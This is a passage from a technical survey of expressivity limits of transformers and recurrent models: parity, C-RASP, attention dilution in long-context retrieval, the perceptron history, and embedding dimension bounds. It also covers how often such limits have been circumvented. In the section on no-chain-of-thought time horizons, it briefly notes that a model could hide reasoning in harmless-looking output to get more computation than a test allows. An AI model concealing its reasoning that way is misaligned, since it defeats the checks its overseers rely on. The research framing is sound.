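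Checking whether a particular link appears in a list looks like another case. Star-free and C-RASP predict that it is hard, and networks failed when they received feedback only on their final answer. Altabaa and colleagues then moved the question in front of the list and gave feedback on every link. With this training, the same kind of network solved the task at every size except 128, where the best seed scored 87%. They interpret the original failure as a failure of learning. But moving the question also simplifies the computation, so the improvement can't be credited to the feedback alone. A decoder that reads the question first can compare each link with it in turn, instead of searching the whole list at the end.

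Whatever the cause, a change to the format and the feedback was enough to remove the failure, and the architecture stayed the same.

### Sensitivity and the shape of the loss landscape

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute transformers' trouble with parity to the loss landscape rather than to an inability to express it. In this landscape, each setting of the weights is a point, and its height is the network's error. Training moves downhill, and it finds a solution in a wide valley more easily than one at the bottom of a narrow hole.

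When attention averages over n symbols, flipping one of them changes the average by only about 1/n. For parity, that small change must reverse the answer. The network can amplify it through layer normalization, which divides a vector by a measure of its spread. If the spread is 0.001, dividing by it makes differences a thousand times larger. But the spread is that small only if the weights make the vector's entries almost equal. A slight random change to the weights makes the entries less equal, which greatly reduces the amplification, so the network computes a different and less sensitive function.

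Hahn and Rofin define sharpness as the average squared change in the output when the weights shift by a small random amount. For a network that answers +1 or −1, they prove that sharpness on very long inputs is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a term that becomes negligible in wide networks. This holds however small the shift is. For parity, the ratio of average sensitivity to n is 1 at every length. For majority it falls roughly as 1/√n, and for reporting the first symbol it is 1/n. These last two ratios approach zero as inputs get longer, so the theorem gives no reason to expect difficulty with those tasks.

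Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of 4 to 30 symbols. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length, reaching about 1 near length 30, while for the other functions it hardly changed. In networks that learned parity on strings of 25 symbols, sharpness jumped just as the error dropped to zero.

They also explain why writing intermediate steps helps with parity. If a network writes the running parity after each symbol, every step depends on only two inputs, the previous result and the next symbol. With these steps written out, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 symbols. TC0 does not explain this benefit, since parity belongs to TC0 and should be easy without intermediate steps.

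These experiments also show that the failure at size 8 depends on how researchers train the network. Hahn and Rofin obtained 39 networks that learned parity on strings of 25 symbols. They trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 1,024 strings, about 20 times as many examples as Altabaa and colleagues used. They discarded the runs that did not converge, so their results don't show how often this training succeeds. They also could not train comparable networks on much longer strings.

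Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity is closest to the true cause of the parity failure. That explanation is plausible for long strings, but less so for size 8. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, parity behaved much like the other functions at length 5 and differed only as strings grew. Their theorem also concerns very long inputs. It covers encoders, not the decoders that generate text, and it describes the loss landscape without proving how training moves through it.

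### How small the region of sensitive functions is

In 2026, Kövér and colleagues proved that the weights for parity occupy zero volume. Their proof strengthens this theory by replacing the average sensitivity with the full distribution of sensitivities across strings. It concerns strings of sensitivity zero, where no single change flips the answer. Parity has no such strings, while majority has very many, because in most strings one side leads by more than one symbol.

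For any string, the weights that produce strong amplification fill a small region, which shrinks as strings get longer. Outside this region, flipping a symbol changes the output too little to reverse a confident answer. Kövér and colleagues show that the probabilities of landing in these regions have a finite sum over all lengths, so almost every setting of the weights has strings of sensitivity zero at every length beyond some point. With L layers and vectors of D numbers, at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of length N have sensitivity zero, whereas parity has no such strings.

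The volume is zero only for weights that compute parity at every length. If a network computes parity correctly for all strings of 25 symbols, a small enough change to its weights won't change any of those answers, so the set of weights that work at that length has nonzero volume. The proof is therefore compatible with networks that learned parity at that length.

The proof also doesn't specify how long is "long enough", but its formula implies a minimum. For a network with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the guarantee can only start beyond about 535 symbols, because at every length from 2 up to that point the guaranteed number of insensitive strings would exceed the total number of strings.

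The theorem covers too many functions to predict what transformers will learn in practice. It applies to every function without insensitive strings, including reporting the first symbol, since flipping that symbol always changes the answer. Yet in the same paper, every transformer trained on that task with strings of 100 symbols learned it perfectly. Kövér and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. They conjecture that the weights that compute majority, which their networks also learned perfectly, fill a region of positive volume.

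Their result also describes random initial weights, and training can move far from those. To connect initial weights to trained ones, they cite work showing that networks tend to generalize toward functions that occupy more volume. The bias persists after training, which makes the link reasonable, but they haven't proved it.

### Predictions that failed

Star-free, AC0 and BAPO all predict that transformers cannot learn majority. In experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, small transformers learned it at every size tested, and networks trained on inputs of up to 32 bits still solved it at 256 bits. All three theories assume that attention selects a fixed number of positions, so they leave out the averaging that majority requires.

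C-RASP has the opposite weakness, since it models averaging but not lookups that depend on content. Transformers learned one-hop induction at fixed sizes, and in five of the 27 configurations they also generalised to size 256. To measure the effect of this omission, Altabaa and colleagues analysed a simple retrieval task. The input lists L keys, each with a value of +1 or −1, and then names one key whose value the network must report. A C-RASP program has to store the whole list in its counts before the named key appears. There are 2^L possible lists, and s counts can take at most (L + 1)^s combinations of values, so s must be at least L / log₂(L + 1). For 1,024 keys, the program needs at least 103 counts. One softmax head can do the same task with vectors of 12 numbers, by matching the named key against those in the list.

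In a test with up to 64 keys, transformers with softmax attention scored 100% every time. Transformers restricted to plain averaging fell to about 55% at 64 keys, close to guessing, even with four layers and vectors of 256 numbers. The theorem predicts that averaging will struggle, but it can't fully account for this result, because a C-RASP program with 64 counts solves the task at that size and a network this large has room for those counts. Here too, training may have failed to find a solution that the network could express.

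Many "easy" predictions also failed. Most of the expressivity theories predict that networks can compute the parity of two or three positions named in the input. The networks learned parity when the positions were hidden and never changed, but not when each input named different positions. TC0 and MPC predict that every task is easy except finding a path between two points. TC0 is only an upper bound, though, so "easy" there means only "not ruled out".

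None of the seven theories accounts for the effect of positional encodings, which mark each token's position in the input. Sinusoidal encodings, which represent positions with waves of different lengths, worked for looking up a symbol by its position. Encodings of relative distance worked for one-hop induction. Only a network with no positional encoding and a special token at the start succeeded on brackets with unlimited nesting.

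That bracket task shows that testing only one design can mislead. In the fixed-length experiment, which used only one kind of encoding, networks trained directly on size 128 failed, but the network without an encoding succeeded at size 256 after training on nothing larger than size 32. An argument that transformers cannot handle longer inputs on some task therefore needs tests with several encodings, or a proof that covers them all.

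### The same models with reasoning on

With reasoning off, the five language models succeeded robustly at only two kinds of task: checking whether every symbol in a string is a 1, and finding a link in a list. Altabaa and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the same prompts with reasoning set to medium. It solved every task up to size 128, the largest they tried, except brackets, addition, and checking whether three named positions all hold a 1. The tasks it solved included parity and the two path-finding tasks, although every theory that applies to path-finding predicts that it is hard.

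Some of the remaining failures may come from the test itself. The bracket task required the model to list, after each input symbol, every symbol that could legally come next. On addition, 3% to 25% of responses, depending on the format, ran out of tokens and were counted as wrong. Excluding them would have raised accuracy at some sizes by up to 58 percentage points but not changed any grade.

The results don't refute the theories, because the theories describe a single pass and so don't cover this experiment. But the results do show that a correct prediction of "hard" implies little about a model that is allowed to write before it answers.

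### What small synthetic tasks cannot show

An experiment on inputs of up to 256 symbols can test whether a theorem about all lengths is a useful forecast at that scale, but it can't confirm or refute the theorem. The scoring makes the test even less direct, because the theorems concern the worst input and the experiments average over random ones. For majority at size 256, a single symbol decides the answer in only about 10% of random strings. A network could be wrong on nearly half of those strings and still pass the 90% threshold if it got everything else right.

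A failure also doesn't show that no transformer can learn the task. On longer inputs, the networks failed to check whether all, or any, of two or three named positions hold a 1, but Altabaa and colleagues say this appears learnable with more data. Networks trained for longer did learn parity, at least on short strings. A laboratory with a strong reason to teach a model some task would train it for far more than 2,048 steps.

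The scores also don't generalize to tasks as a whole. Altabaa and colleagues chose the tasks partly because the theories disagree about them, and several of the tasks are close variants of each other, so a theory that is wrong about nested brackets can lose as many as four points for one mistake.

Small networks are not even a reliable guide to large ones on the same tasks. The small networks learned majority and one-hop induction, which the language models failed, but did not learn to find links in a list, which a language model could do. Using the fixed-length results to predict the language models' results would have been right for 11 of 17 tasks, while predicting "hard" every time would have been right for 15. The language models had learned from broad data instead of thousands of examples of one task, and they differed from the small networks in size, tokenization and training methods.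 The study can't separate the effects of these differences, so it doesn't show which of the language models' failures would remain if a developer trained them on the task.

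## Tests on large pretrained models

In the language models that people use, extra layers could mean that a theoretical limit applies only to inputs that don't matter in practice. Pretraining, the general training on vast amounts of text before any particular task, could produce skills that the small networks never acquired, or leave weaknesses that no theorem predicts.

### How much a model can do without writing

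A model that answers at once, with no chain of thought (CoT), has very few forward passes to work out the answer. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured how much models can do under this limit. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks, and used prompts and output-format restrictions to stop the models from reasoning in writing first. The questions covered mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use, and safety topics such as hiding messages in text.

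The researchers estimated how long a person would need to answer each question with paper, pencil and a calculator. Some of these times came from existing data or small trials with people, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. The researchers fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5.5 has a time horizon of about three minutes. Horizons have doubled every 373 days since 2019, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, the horizon will be about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. A second measure replaces human time with the smallest number of tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve the question in eight attempts. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 correctly answers half the questions for which o3-mini needs about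 1,500 tokens, and this token count doubles every 437 days. Ward and colleagues compare these results with an earlier study of software tasks by Kwa and colleagues, in which models could reason in writing and the horizon doubled every 182 days.

This growth neither follows from the theorems about a single pass nor contradicts them. The TC0 bound applies to every transformer with a fixed number of layers, including GPT-2 and far stronger successors, and it gives no number to compare with three minutes. Human time is also a poor measure of depth, since a circuit can compute a long sum in a few parallel stages, and a model may remember a fact that takes a person minutes to derive. Horizons can therefore grow because developers add layers or width, or because training makes better use of existing layers. For tasks that must be done in sequence, growth at a fixed depth should eventually stop,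 but no theorem gives the point at which it would.

An average over many benchmarks also hides large differences between tasks. With reasoning turned off, the five language models in Altabaa and colleagues' test failed to compute the parity of 128 symbols, which a person could work out by counting in a minute or two. Conversely, a model with a three-minute horizon correctly answers some questions that take people much longer.

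Ward and colleagues describe the horizon as a lower bound. Reasoning models rarely have to answer at once, so the format may hold them back, and better prompts could raise their scores. A model could also learn to encode reasoning in harmless-looking output, which would give it more passes than the test allowed. Human time is a less reliable part of the measure, because some questions test recall and a model estimated many of the times. "Three minutes" may therefore overstate how much reasoning took place, even if the test understates what the model can do. The trend is more reliable than the horizon's exact length, since it stayed roughly the same when the researchers kept only the questions with measured human times or dropped any single model. Claiming that a model cannot plan something silently would require an upper bound, which this experiment cannot provide.

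### Finding one document among ten thousand

Attention dilution is easier to check inside a model, because its formula predicts a quantity that researchers can measure. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion weights to read a collection of documents and a search query, then answer with the four-digit code of the relevant document. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on up to 10,000, or about 950,000 tokens. They compared it with a dense retriever that had the same base model and training data. Dense retrieval, the standard search method, turns the query and each document into vectors and picks the closest match.

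The table gives the percentage of 400 web search queries for which each system put the right document first.

| Documents | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.8 | 75.2 | 43.8 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| With length-aware softmax | 95.5 | 74.5 | 49.8 | 33.8 | 16.5 |
| With a shortlist of documents | 96.0 | 74.5 | 50.7 | 38.2 | 18.8 |
| Dense retriever | 95.5 | 75.2 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 20.2 |
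| Gemini-3-flash | 95.0 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 35.0 | 16.2 |

To find the cause of the collapse, Gollapudi and colleagues examined the layer where the first digit of the model's answer becomes fixed. The part of the attention output that came from the right document was 91% as large as the whole output with 500 documents, but only 1% as large with 10,000. The whole output shrank by only about a third, because content from wrong documents replaced the lost content.

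The dilution formula shows how much of this is due to length alone. In the six heads that perform the search, the right document's share of the attention weight fell from 82% to 0.18%. If its score margin over the other documents had stayed the same, a collection 20 times as large would have divided its odds by 20, leaving a share of about 19%. Its odds actually fell by a factor of about 2,800, and the remaining factor of 140 came from a drop in its score relative to the others.

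The theorem doesn't cover this second effect. The model encodes each document separately, so a document's own vectors hardly change as the collection grows. Yet the right document's top score fell from 25.3 to 13.9, so the query's vector must have changed. That vector has already drawn on the whole collection in earlier layers, and dilution there may have made it less precise. Another possible explanation is that the model never saw more than 256 documents in training. The study doesn't separate the two.

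The larger collections are also harder because they contain more lookalikes, which the researchers chose for their resemblance to a right answer. The full set has 24 for each query. The set of 500 consists of the right documents for all 400 queries plus 100 others, so most queries have none of their own lookalikes in it. The dense retriever never spreads attention across the collection, yet it falls from 95.5% to 20.2%. Gollapudi and colleagues cite Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model they tested without extra training, as evidence that the collapse is general. But its results are within four points of the dense retriever's at every size, so the lookalikes could account for nearly all of its decline. Dilution is needed only to explain why the small model does so much worse than the dense retriever at 2,500 documents and above.

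Two changes closed most of that gap. The first multiplies the attention scores by a learned factor and by the logarithm of the number of documents. The second uses the model's attention in layer 16 to shortlist the 256 most promising documents and hides the rest from later layers. Together they brought the result for 10,000 documents to about 20%. On HotpotQA, whose questions each have two relevant documents, the shortlist alone raised the model's result from 0.5% to 78.5%, compared with 79.5% for the dense retriever. On a test of literal word matching, where dense retrieval is weak, the model with both changes scored 13.5% and the dense retriever scored 2.9%. Adding an attention sink hardly helped, as the formula implies.

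These repairs are better evidence for the diagnosis than the measurements are, because they show that changing attention reduces the failures. The evidence from the shortlist is ambiguous, though, because the shortlist also returns the later layers to the number of documents they handled in training. Anyone who had cited the original result, one query in 400, in a safety argument as proof that such a model cannot find a dangerous passage in a million tokens would have been wrong as soon as a developer added the shortlist.

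### Copying and retrieval after pretraining

Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked in *Born a Transformer* whether pretraining removes weaknesses that C-RASP predicts. They used a version of C-RASP that can also refer to neighbouring positions. A program in this version can find the first occurrence of a symbol and report the symbol next to it, but no program can do the same for the last occurrence. A program can copy a string whose symbols are all different, but not every string with repeats. The direction of copying makes no difference, so copying backwards should be as easy as forwards.

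Repeated tokens cause trouble because transformers copy by a lookup like one-hop induction. Attention heads called induction heads find where the token just written appears in the original and retrieve the token that follows it. If the token appears twice with different successors, this rule doesn't determine which one to write next.

The researchers first put examples in the prompts of four open models, two from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family, with 7 to 70 billion weights. On strings of 10 to 50 symbols, the results did not match the theory. The models copied strings with repeats almost perfectly, which C-RASP predicts is hard, and did poorly at retrieval from the first occurrence, which it predicts is easy. They were also consistently better at looking to the right than to the left. At these lengths, what the models learned in pretraining seems to have mattered more than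 the limits of the architecture.

The same models made errors when they copied paragraphs of about 500 tokens of shuffled mock Latin full of repeats, while even the smaller ones copied passages of that length from recent research papers without a mistake. Nearly every error began at a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the paragraph. This fits the theory, but such tokens made up about 45% of the distinct tokens and, since they recur, probably more of the running text. Veitsman and colleagues also looked only at copies of roughly the right length and focused on the nature of the errors, so the experiment doesn't measure how common errors are.

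For a cleaner test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, on each task with inputs of up to 100 symbols, then tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. It stayed perfect on all six tasks that have a C-RASP program and lost accuracy on all four that don't. The gap between left and right largely disappeared. When the researchers disabled the induction heads in the fine-tuned model, accuracy on forward copying dropped to zero and backward copying was unaffected. Disabling the heads that look backwards had the opposite effect. Pretraining had evidently strengthened one set of heads more than the other, and a little fine-tuning corrected that but didn't remove the failures on longer inputs.

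Ten correct predictions out of ten are impressive, but they cover only one model and one doubling of length. The formal guarantee also applies only to models that use absolute position encodings, as GPT-2 does. Altabaa and colleagues found a few small networks with relative-distance encodings that did generalize on one-hop induction, the same task as retrieval from the last occurrence. Veitsman and colleagues leave open whether length generalization matters for models already trained on very long inputs.

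### From a theorem to a number of steps

*The Deterministic Horizon* gives a specific threshold, unlike the theorems about all lengths, but for written reasoning, not a single pass. In the main test, models rearranged 8 to 16 items by swapping neighbours and wrote out the arrangement after each swap. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. GPT-4o solved 87.5% of the puzzles up to depth 10 and 6.6% of those beyond depth 50. Across twelve models, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy crossed 50% at depths ranging from 19 for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini.

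One theorem in the paper limits how much information a single attention layer can read. With rough guesses for GPT-4o's dimensions, the limit is 18,425 bits. Keeping track of 16 items takes only 44.3 bits, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the theorem doesn't rule out this task.

The threshold comes from a different theorem, which assumes that the chance of a mistake at step i, after a correct history, is a + bi. The chance of getting through m steps without a mistake is then at most

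exp(−am − b·m(m + 1)/2).

For GPT-4o, a is 0.02 and b is 0.001. At 22 steps the exponent is −(0.44 + 0.253), which gives a chance of 50%. The derivation is correct, but nothing in it depends on attention, so it would apply equally to a clerk with the same error rates. The researchers also obtained a and b by fitting the accuracy curve, so the formula's 50% point mostly reproduces the one in the data. Expressivity theory gives no reason to expect a length limit here, since a transformer that writes down each arrangement can in principle compose permutation sequences of any length.

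The threshold also depends on the choice of 50%. The same formula gives 2.4 steps for 95% reliability and about 51 for an attacker who needs to succeed only one time in ten.

The researchers propose that errors increase with depth because attention spreads out as the written solution grows. They measured the entropy of attention in five open models (two Llama models, Qwen-2.5-72B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B) and found correlations with accuracy between −0.68 and −0.74. These figures give the explanation little support. Entropy rises and accuracy falls as a solution gets longer, so the two would correlate even if neither affected the other. Part of the rise in entropy is also automatic, because the maximum possible entropy grows with the number of tokens. The researchers estimate that the measured rise accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors required by their model of errors.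 They attribute the rest to a loss of attention on the relevant tokens, which they did not measure. It would be more informative to compare solutions of equal length but different entropy, or to sharpen attention and see whether errors fall.

Other evidence in the paper has similar problems. Cutting Llama-3.3-70B's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 barely changed its threshold, but its solutions averaged about 1,400 tokens, so the cut removed space it wasn't using. Fine-tuning on 5,000 worked solutions raised accuracy beyond depth 20 by only 0.9 percentage points, but this was tested on a single model with 8 billion weights. The thresholds are also hard to reconcile with the other results. Llama-3.3-70B has a threshold of 28 and GPT-4o one of 22, yet Llama solved fewer of the puzzles deeper than 20 (24.6% against 28.3%). For both of Llama's figures to be right, its accuracy would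 have to fall from 50% at depth 28 to an average of roughly 10% beyond it, whereas the formula describes a gradual decline.

The range of 19 to 31 steps therefore roughly measures how reliably models up to late 2025 worked through one kind of task in writing, and neither theorem implies that this range is a limit on transformers.

### Testing a claim about every length

Tests on large models, like tests on small networks, cannot confirm or refute a theorem about all lengths. A model that fails at 500 tokens may fail for the reason the theorem describes, or because of its training or the prompt. If a model copies 1,500 random strings without an error, its error rate on such strings is probably below 0.2%, but the test is unlikely to have included the string that is hardest for the model to copy.

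Comparisons can still provide evidence about the cause. Retrieval from the first occurrence and retrieval from the last use the same kind of strings at the same lengths, so a general weakness on long inputs cannot explain why GPT-2 failed at only one of them. In the search experiment, the dilution formula predicted the size of the decline from length alone, which exposed a second, larger cause. A repair that removes one of a theorem's assumptions also helps, because the failure should shrink if the theorem explains it.

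These comparisons don't show the length at which another model will begin to fail, since that depends on margins and training data, which differ between models. A developer who needs to know how a model behaves on a million tokens has to test it at that length with realistic material. Gollapudi and colleagues describe a model trained for long inputs that is nearly perfect at finding a planted sentence in a long text, but on their 10,000 documents it found the right one for 16% of queries.

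## How often the limits have been worked around

Proofs that a neural network cannot do something are rarely wrong. Far more often, someone builds a network that the proof doesn't cover or finds another way to do the task. The theorem remains true, but it can no longer be used to predict what systems can do. Anyone relying on a limit to hold for as long as a system is in use needs to know how often and how quickly people find such workarounds.

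### Perceptrons

The best-known case is Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969). A perceptron, as they defined it, has a layer of detectors that each take some of the input's points and output yes or no. It adds up these outputs using learned weights and compares the total with a threshold. Training changes only the weights, not the detectors. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one detector covers every point. They also proved that deciding whether a drawn figure is connected requires detectors that cover more and more points as the picture grows.

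Suppose a perceptron computes the parity of n points using detectors that each depend on at most k of them. Rearranging the points doesn't change their parity, so averaging the weighted total over all rearrangements still gives a correct perceptron. The averaged total depends only on the number of 1s, and it is a polynomial of degree at most k in that number. It must be below the threshold for no 1s, above it for one, below it for two, and so on, so it crosses the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a fixed level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

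Many readers took the limits proved in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* to apply to neural networks in general, although historians disagree about how much the book contributed to the field's decline in the 1970s. Its theorems covered only networks with one layer of trained weights. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could compute parity, but nobody had a good way to train them. They also judged intuitively that extending their work to deeper networks would be sterile, and readers could easily mistake this guess for part of the mathematics.

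The guess was wrong. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described a network with one hidden layer that computes parity, and showed that a network with random initial weights can learn the task. As Chiang and Cholak recount in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), the version for strings of n symbols has n hidden units, and the j-th unit switches on if the string contains at least j 1s. The output unit adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. For 1011, the first three units are on, and 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the parity is odd. The trained network doesn't contradict the theorem, because every hidden unit receives the whole string. The theorem, from 17 years earlier, covers fixed detectors that each receive only part of it.

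### Hand-built weights for parity

Hahn's 2019 proof about parity covered only hard attention. It left open whether a softmax transformer could always be right, even though its confidence must fall as strings get longer. Chiang and Cholak settled the question by writing down the weights. Their transformer is an encoder with two layers and vectors of nine numbers. Its positional encoding gives each token its position as a fraction of the input's length, along with +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. The network then works as follows:

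1. A head in the first layer averages over the whole input, which gives the share of 1s.
2. The feed-forward network compares this share with each position's fraction, and marks the position whose number equals the count of 1s.
3. Two heads in the second layer look for the mark, one giving more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions.
4. The network subtracts the second head's result from the first, and the answer is "odd" if the difference is positive.

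If a string has three 1s, for example, the mark lands on position 3, which is odd.

The network made no mistakes in tests on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, but it had very little confidence in its answers. With typical weights, it gives an odd string of 1,000 tokens a probability of about 0.5000004 of being odd, so Hahn's result on confidence held. Chiang and Cholak then got around that result too, by using layer normalization without its small stabilizing constant. Hahn's proof assumes that a small change to a vector has a limited effect, and dividing by a spread close to zero breaks that assumption. Real implementations include the constant, so this second workaround is only theoretical.

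Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers with the same numbers of layers and heads and the same positional encoding as their hand-built network, but none learned parity under any of the settings they tried. To see why, they varied only the weight that computes the share of 1s in the hand-built network. Its correct value is 1, and the error rises and falls so rapidly around that value that gradient descent would struggle to reach it. A small change in the weight can reverse the answer. If a string contains 500 1s, a weight of 1.002 turns the count into 501, which moves the mark by one position.

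The positional encoding in the earlier two-layer construction depends on the length of the input. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removed that dependence but needs three layers. Neither construction made parity easier to learn. Someone who cited Hahn in 2019 as proof that transformers cannot compute parity was wrong about what the weights could express, but right about what trained transformers would do.

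### State-space models and the order of events

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that two popular state-space models, S4 and Mamba, have much the same limits as transformers, even though state-space models read tokens in order and so look well suited to tracking a changing situation. At each token, a layer multiplies its memory by a matrix and adds something computed from the new token. S4 uses the same matrix for every token. Mamba's matrix depends on the token but is diagonal, so it rescales each number in the memory without mixing them. A TC0 circuit can compute the combined effect of many such steps at once, because this requires only powers of one matrix or products of ordinary numbers.

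If TC0 differs from NC1, neither design can compose arbitrarily long sequences of permutations of five objects. Following a chess game is just as hard if the record gives only the starting and target square of each move. Merrill and colleagues showed this with a board on which a fixed sequence of 12 moves exchanges two pieces, so a list of swaps can be translated into a list of legal moves.

The same paper contains a workaround. If the matrix depends on the token and can mix the numbers in the memory, a single layer can simulate any finite-state machine. In experiments with permutations of five objects, one layer of this modified design was enough at every length tested, whereas S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew. Those three also needed more layers on a comparison task inside TC0, so the theorem can't fully explain why they needed them. Merrill and colleagues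 left open whether the modified design would be practical for large language models.

Mamba also failed at parity, which is inside TC0. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) extended an earlier proof by Sarrof and colleagues that explains why. Suppose the memory is one number and the input is a long run of 1s, so that the layer multiplies by the same number at every step. If that multiplier is between 0 and 1, the memory moves steadily towards a fixed value until rounding makes one step indistinguishable from the next. If the multiplier is −1 and the layer then adds 1, the memory alternates between 0 and 1, as parity requires. Designers had restricted the multipliers to between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues widened the range to between −1 and 1 without adding computation.

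They trained the models on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 256, using a scale on which guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. Mamba's best score on parity rose from 0 to 1, and that of DeltaNet, a related design with a richer matrix, rose from 0.017 to 1. On arithmetic with remainders, DeltaNet improved from 0.31 to 0.97, but Mamba only from 0.10 to 0.24. The difference fits another of their theorems, which shows that counting in threes requires something like a rotation. Mamba's matrix is diagonal and contains only real numbers, so it cannot produce one.

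Permutations of five objects were harder. With the wider range, DeltaNet's matrix can swap two entries of the memory, and a single layer learned sequences of swaps alone. But one permutation of five objects can require up to four swaps, and on ordinary sequences every model failed before length 30. Spreading each permutation over four tokens made the task easier, and a five-layer DeltaNet could then follow about 50 permutations. DeltaProduct, a successor described in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), changes the model instead, making several updates per token.

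Mamba-3 (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) rotates parts of its memory by an angle that depends on the token. A half turn for each 1 computes parity, and a third of a turn counts in threes. The model solved arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing. With 1.5 billion weights, it also scored 0.6 percentage points higher on language benchmarks than the next best model, so the new ability did not reduce general performance. However, rotations within one plane give the same result in any order, so the TC0 argument about diagonal matrices should still apply. Mamba-3 would then be unable to track permutations of five objects.

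Trained models also do not always learn to do everything their design allows. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) compared four relatives of DeltaNet on permutations of three objects, and only Gated DeltaProduct learned the task with a single layer. The task is difficult partly because small errors build up in the memory. A linear update cannot shrink them without also shrinking the differences between the states that the model has to tell apart.

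Commercial developers have been slow to adopt even the fix for parity, which needs no extra compute. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7 billion weights in which three out of four layers are Gated DeltaNet layers with the wider range. The paper notes that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use the same kind of layer without the wider range. So in April 2026, 17 months after Grazzi and colleagues published the fix, the parity limit still applied to the recurrent layers of several large models. Those models also contain attention layers, so the theorem doesn't cover them as a whole.

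### Two limits that have held

A recurrent layer with a fixed memory cannot copy arbitrarily long texts, whatever its weights, because a memory of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b texts. Designers work around this limit by adding attention layers, whose memory grows with the text. In Olmo Hybrid, a recurrent layer stores about 550,000 numbers, while a full attention layer of the kind in its predecessor would store about 268 million for a text of 32,000 tokens.

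The counting argument is still a poor guide to when recall fails. At 16 bits each, 550,000 numbers can store roughly half a million random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. If a recurrent model forgets something after a few thousand tokens, the reason must be how it stores and retrieves information, which a better design could improve.

The second limit concerns dense retrieval, the search method that compares one vector per query with one per document. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions the vectors need if any set of k documents out of n might be the right answer to some query. All vectors have length one, and every relevant document must outscore every irrelevant one by at least 2γ. The number of dimensions must then be at least

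log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets of k documents.

The proof starts from the fact that two queries with different right answers must have vectors at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, the larger ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of the smaller ones. The proof relies on no unproven conjecture and holds for any training method.

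The bound is also relevant at the embedding sizes used in practice. For a million documents and a γ of 0.1, roughly typical of real models, retrieving every possible pair requires at least 12 dimensions, every set of 100 at least 425, and every set of 1,000 at least 3,296. Web-scale search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096. But users don't ask for every possible set of documents, and the theorem doesn't show which sets will fail.

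Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test real models. Each of its 50,000 short documents lists things a fictional person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Every query has two right answers from the same group of 46 documents, and nearly every possible pair in that group is the answer to some query. Strong single-vector models struggled to place even 20% of the right documents among their first 100 results. The table shows their results on a smaller version with only those 46 documents.

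| System | Right documents in the first two results |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding, one vector | 19.0% |
| Gemini Embedding, one vector | 33.7% |
| Promptriever, one vector (the best of its kind) | 54.3% |
| ModernColBERT, many vectors | 83.5% |
| BM25, word matching | 97.8% |

A multi-vector model such as ModernColBERT keeps one vector for each token and matches each query token with the closest document token. BM25, an older method based on shared words, did best here, but it lost about 89% of its score when synonyms replaced the items in the documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly.

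The single-vector models failed on LIMIT mainly because of how they turn text into vectors, and the dimension bound does not explain the failure. The bound depends only on the number of distinct answers, and for 1,000 answers it requires three dimensions. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly instead of having a language model produce them, 12 dimensions were enough for the small dataset, while the models that failed had up to 4,096. Training one model on similar examples barely helped, although it could learn the test queries themselves. A better model might therefore do well on LIMIT without conflicting with the theorem.

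The first version of the paper proved a bound that did not assume a minimum score gap. The proof was correct, but an older result shows that without such a gap, and with unlimited numerical precision, about 2k dimensions are enough to retrieve any k documents from a collection of any size. For pairs, this means about four dimensions. The useful bound depends on the score gap, which real systems need because their numbers are rounded and their data is noisy.

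Getting around the revised theorem requires giving up the single fixed-size vector per document. The multi-vector alternative dates from 2020, five years before the bound. Search systems still use single vectors for the first stage because comparing them takes little compute, and having a large model read every document would be impractical at web scale.

### The record

The table includes limits that have a clear date, an exact statement and a known response. It also includes the limits on fixed memory and single vectors because they have held.

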